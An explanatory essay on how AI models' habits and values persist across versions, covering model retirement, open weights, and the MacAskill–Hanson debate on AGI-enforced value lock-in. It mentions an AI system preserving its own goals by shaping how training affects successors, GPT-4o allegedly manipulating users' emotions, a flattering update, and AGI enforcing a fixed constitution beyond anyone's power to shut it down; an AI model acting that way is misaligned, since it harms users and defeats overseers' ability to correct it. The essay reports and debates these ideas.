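A developer can often correct a specific habit, as OpenAI did with the goblins. General attitudes are harder to correct because it is less clear which training examples produced them, and they may carry over to new models trained on old models' answers.

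Writing about AI could have a similar effect. Forethought cites experiments in which models trained on descriptions of badly behaved AI behaved worse themselves. Later training removed most of the effect, but not all. A future ChatGPT might therefore pick up some of its character from articles and complaints about versions that no longer exist. A developer couldn't delete all that text from the web, but it could filter it out of its training data.

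Developers intend their published rules to be temporary. OpenAI writes its Model Spec to cover at most the next three months, and Anthropic expects to make important changes to its constitution for Claude. But Forethought expects most revisions to be small. Legal, technical and safety teams have to agree on them, and the company may have adapted its training methods to the existing rules. The company has also learned from billions of conversations where those rules go wrong, while new ones might fail in unexpected ways. These are good reasons to expect delay, though a determined company could overcome all of them.

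Businesses build software that depends on a model behaving in certain ways. For example, a company may rely on the model to refuse blatantly harmful requests, and would have to add its own filter if a new model did not. Forethought compares such expectations to technical standards for the web, which can last for decades because so many programs depend on them.

Customers who depend on a model cannot always make its developer keep the old weights. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model from its service for software developers, except where safety or legal concerns require a faster change. But it announced the final shutdown of GPT-4o's text versions only three months ahead. Versions that customers had trained further for their own purposes will stop working on the same day. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) describes a scramble in October,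 when OpenAI shut down old versions of GPT-4 and o1 and businesses had to name a different model in their software.

When OpenAI retires a model, it recommends one of its own newer models as the replacement, which helps it keep the customer. But a business that has to retest everything anyway may also try Claude or Gemini, so frequent retirements could make business customers more likely to switch developers.

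Laws can outlast a model because its successor has to obey them too. Any new version of DeepSeek offered to the Chinese public must comply with China's rules on political content. Public expectations can also persist when a model is replaced, and Forethought expects them mostly to protect behaviour that people approve of. If everyone knows that the leading models do not favour their makers or the government of the day, a company whose new model did so would attract attention. Without that standard, people might not notice the same bias.

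Users' habits are the hardest to judge, because no experiment has followed people through years of daily use.

Most of these things would preserve habits that developers have in common rather than one company's model. Rival developers share the web, face many of the same laws and serve users with similar tastes, so a habit could survive even if its original developer went out of business. The main exceptions are a company's private training data and its own rules, which rivals don't share.

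All this inertia comes from how people already use models. New uses, such as agents that negotiate with strangers, have much less of it. Forethought notes that a Claude model running a vending machine might give absurdly generous discounts to customers who ask nicely, or drive an extremely hard bargain. There is no convention yet for how such an agent should treat people who are not its users. Whichever convention becomes common first could be hard to change, because businesses and the people who deal with their agents would come to rely on it.

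### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering update because it controlled every copy. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out at the time that a developer cannot roll back an open model. If Alibaba publishes a better Qwen, copies of the earlier versions will keep working unchanged on other people's computers.

A developer therefore has to consider the risks before it publishes a model's weights. The Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risks and planned to publish them about two weeks after launch, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If someone discovers a serious flaw after the weights are published, Z.ai can warn people and offer a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone switch.

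Permanent copies of a model's weights do little to entrench it. Llama's weights still work, but most people who build on open models have moved to Qwen. An old model, like Latin, is still available to anyone who wants to use it, but availability alone doesn't make others use it.

Some of GPT-4o's supporters want this kind of permanence. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version. It argued that OpenAI's 2024 assessment had rated the model's cybersecurity, biological and autonomy risks as low. As a fallback, the coalition asked OpenAI to promise not to delete the weights. 量子位 reports that OpenAI had not responded by October.

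That assessment does not settle the matter. Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 allege that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations, which is a different danger from helping someone make a weapon. If OpenAI published the weights and the allegations proved true, it could not correct the copies.

A company can keep old weights without publishing them. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released to the public, for at least as long as the company exists. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users. Preserving weights makes a replacement reversible if someone still has suitable hardware and software. Languages have no equivalent of preserved weights. The revivers of Hebrew had many texts but still had to raise children who spoke it.

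### Who decides what everyone gets?

OpenAI took about five days to release and reverse the flattering update, and the release took only two. No language policy has ever changed how 500 million people communicate that quickly. When Rwanda switched its schools to English, the government still needed teachers who could speak it, whereas a developer replacing a model only has to direct requests to different files.

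Customers who paid OpenAI more could generally keep GPT-4o longer. Free users lost it in August 2025 and never got it back. Individual subscribers kept it until February 2026 and some organisations until April, while software developers have until January 2027. Even for large customers, paying more mainly delays the replacement. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that company and university workspaces move to the newest models automatically, though they can turn on some older ones temporarily.

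Users do have some influence. They can switch to a rival, though habits and stored memories may make that harder, and in August 2025 their complaints worked within days. After the flattery episode, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give people more control over how ChatGPT behaves. But people complain only about changes they notice and dislike. If a new model described one political party slightly more favorably, the change could reach every user before anyone had compared enough answers to notice it.

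Central control therefore makes a dominant product's values less predictable than its market share. ChatGPT could keep most of its users for twenty years while changes in its owners, staff and political outlook changed its models too. English changes slowly, so its speakers don't face sudden revisions, but users of an AI model can face them unless the developer or the law prevents it or they have a downloaded copy.

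### When replacement might stop

So far, developers have replaced models whenever they wanted to. The danger of lock-in arises when the people with that power become unwilling or unable to use it.

Rules written for a chatbot in 2026 could end up governing far more capable systems if their developers are rushed. Forethought imagines a period of two or three months in which AI systems design their own successors and their intelligence doubles every week, which would be roughly a thousandfold increase after ten weeks. The people in charge would face urgent decisions every day, so they might train each new system to follow the previous one's rules. AI could help rewrite the rules, but people who suspected it of working against them would have good reason to refuse its help. People dispute whether such rapid progress is likely, but the scenario gives a reason to write and test alternative rules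 beforehand.

In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can do, would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values almost perfectly. They argue that it would also make it possible to build institutions that pursued those values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. This is a claim about feasibility, which is weaker than a prediction that anyone will do it.

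The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar case to a wide audience in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares society to molten glass that people can still shape, until "at some point, the glass might cool, set". In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he describes how a single dominant power might do this with a constitution:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
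2. It gives the AGI enough power to enforce the constitution, for example by making every military and police robot obey it.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original AGI to check whether later versions have drifted from the constitution.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Because weights are files, developers can easily replace a model, but a ruler could also preserve one exactly, which no government has ever been able to do with a loyal official.

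The argument depends on at least three assumptions: one actor gains control, the AI preserves its goals faithfully, and no outsider can overthrow the arrangement.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts all three in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias review of the book. He thinks only a sudden leap by a single AI system could plausibly give one actor such control, and he considers that unlikely. MacAskill replies in part that a world government is not essential. One country could lock in its own constitution and keep a stable share of power, or two countries could have AI enforce a permanent treaty between them. This makes the first condition less demanding, but each country would still have to be safe from the others.

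Hanson points out that immortality does not guarantee stable goals. Cities, firms and nations can outlive their founders by centuries, but their values change, and old software stops working as everything around it changes. Reloading the original AGI answers part of this objection, because it gives the guardians something fixed to compare later versions with. But a perfect copy would preserve any flaw in the original, and the comparison would not reveal it. Tests may miss the flaw too, as OpenAI's did with a flattering model in 2025. An exact copy also might not be able to apply an old constitution to situations its writers never imagined.

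An AI system might also help preserve its own goals if it could work out how its behaviour in training would shape later models. Those goals might not be the ones its developer intended.

The condition about outsiders becomes harder to meet as the period gets longer. If an arrangement has a constant chance *p* of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting *T* years is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. For even odds of survival, *p* can be at most about 1 in 1,400 over a thousand years and about 1 in 1.4 million over a million years. The second figure is a far lower risk of collapse than that of any government in history.

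MacAskill expects the risk of the arrangement ending to fall over time. Leaders who never died would not need successors, a society that had discovered nearly everything would face few surprises from new technology, and a single world power would have no foreign enemies. If the annual risk began at 1 in 1,000 and halved every century, the arrangement would have about an 82% chance of lasting indefinitely, because most of the danger would come in the first few hundred years. The dispute is mostly about whether the risk would keep falling. Hanson notes that even a secure world power might meet competition from aliens in about a billion years, which could end the arrangement, but too late to help almost anyone living under it.

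Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) disputes MacAskill's historical claim that societies tend to be flexible early and rigid later. The record of dominant languages does not clearly support it either, since French lost its place in diplomacy and German its place in science after both had seemed secure. MacAskill can reply that those positions depended on mortal people who could change their minds, and that AGI might alter that.

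Even supporters of the lock-in argument have been cautious. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, called lock-in one of the weakest points in his case and his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" (Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*). Finnveden and colleagues supplied a more detailed argument the following year. MacAskill is not confident that the events he describes will happen, but he expects this century to settle about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future will be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

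Hanson also warns that attempts to prevent lock-in could cause it. MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to limit competition between values while humanity reflects on what is good. Hanson replies that an institution with that much power might lock in its own values. For such an institution to be temporary, it would have to be unable to remove the mechanism for ending its power, and neither writer shows how to guarantee this.

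This route to lock-in differs from linguistic imperialism in almost every mechanism. English depends on parents, teachers and students to pass it on in each generation, and any of them can choose differently. In MacAskill's scenario, machines maintain the regime, and the people who might object have no power to stop them. He even imagines rulers designing later generations to approve of the regime, so the regime would not need prestige or persuasion to last.

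A government or company could in principle take control with a system that the public had never used, and ChatGPT could dominate the consumer market without giving OpenAI any means of enforcing a constitution. Market shares and borrowed vocabulary are therefore poor evidence about this danger. It would be more relevant to know who controls the most capable systems and the armed forces that use them, and whether anyone else could still shut those systems down.
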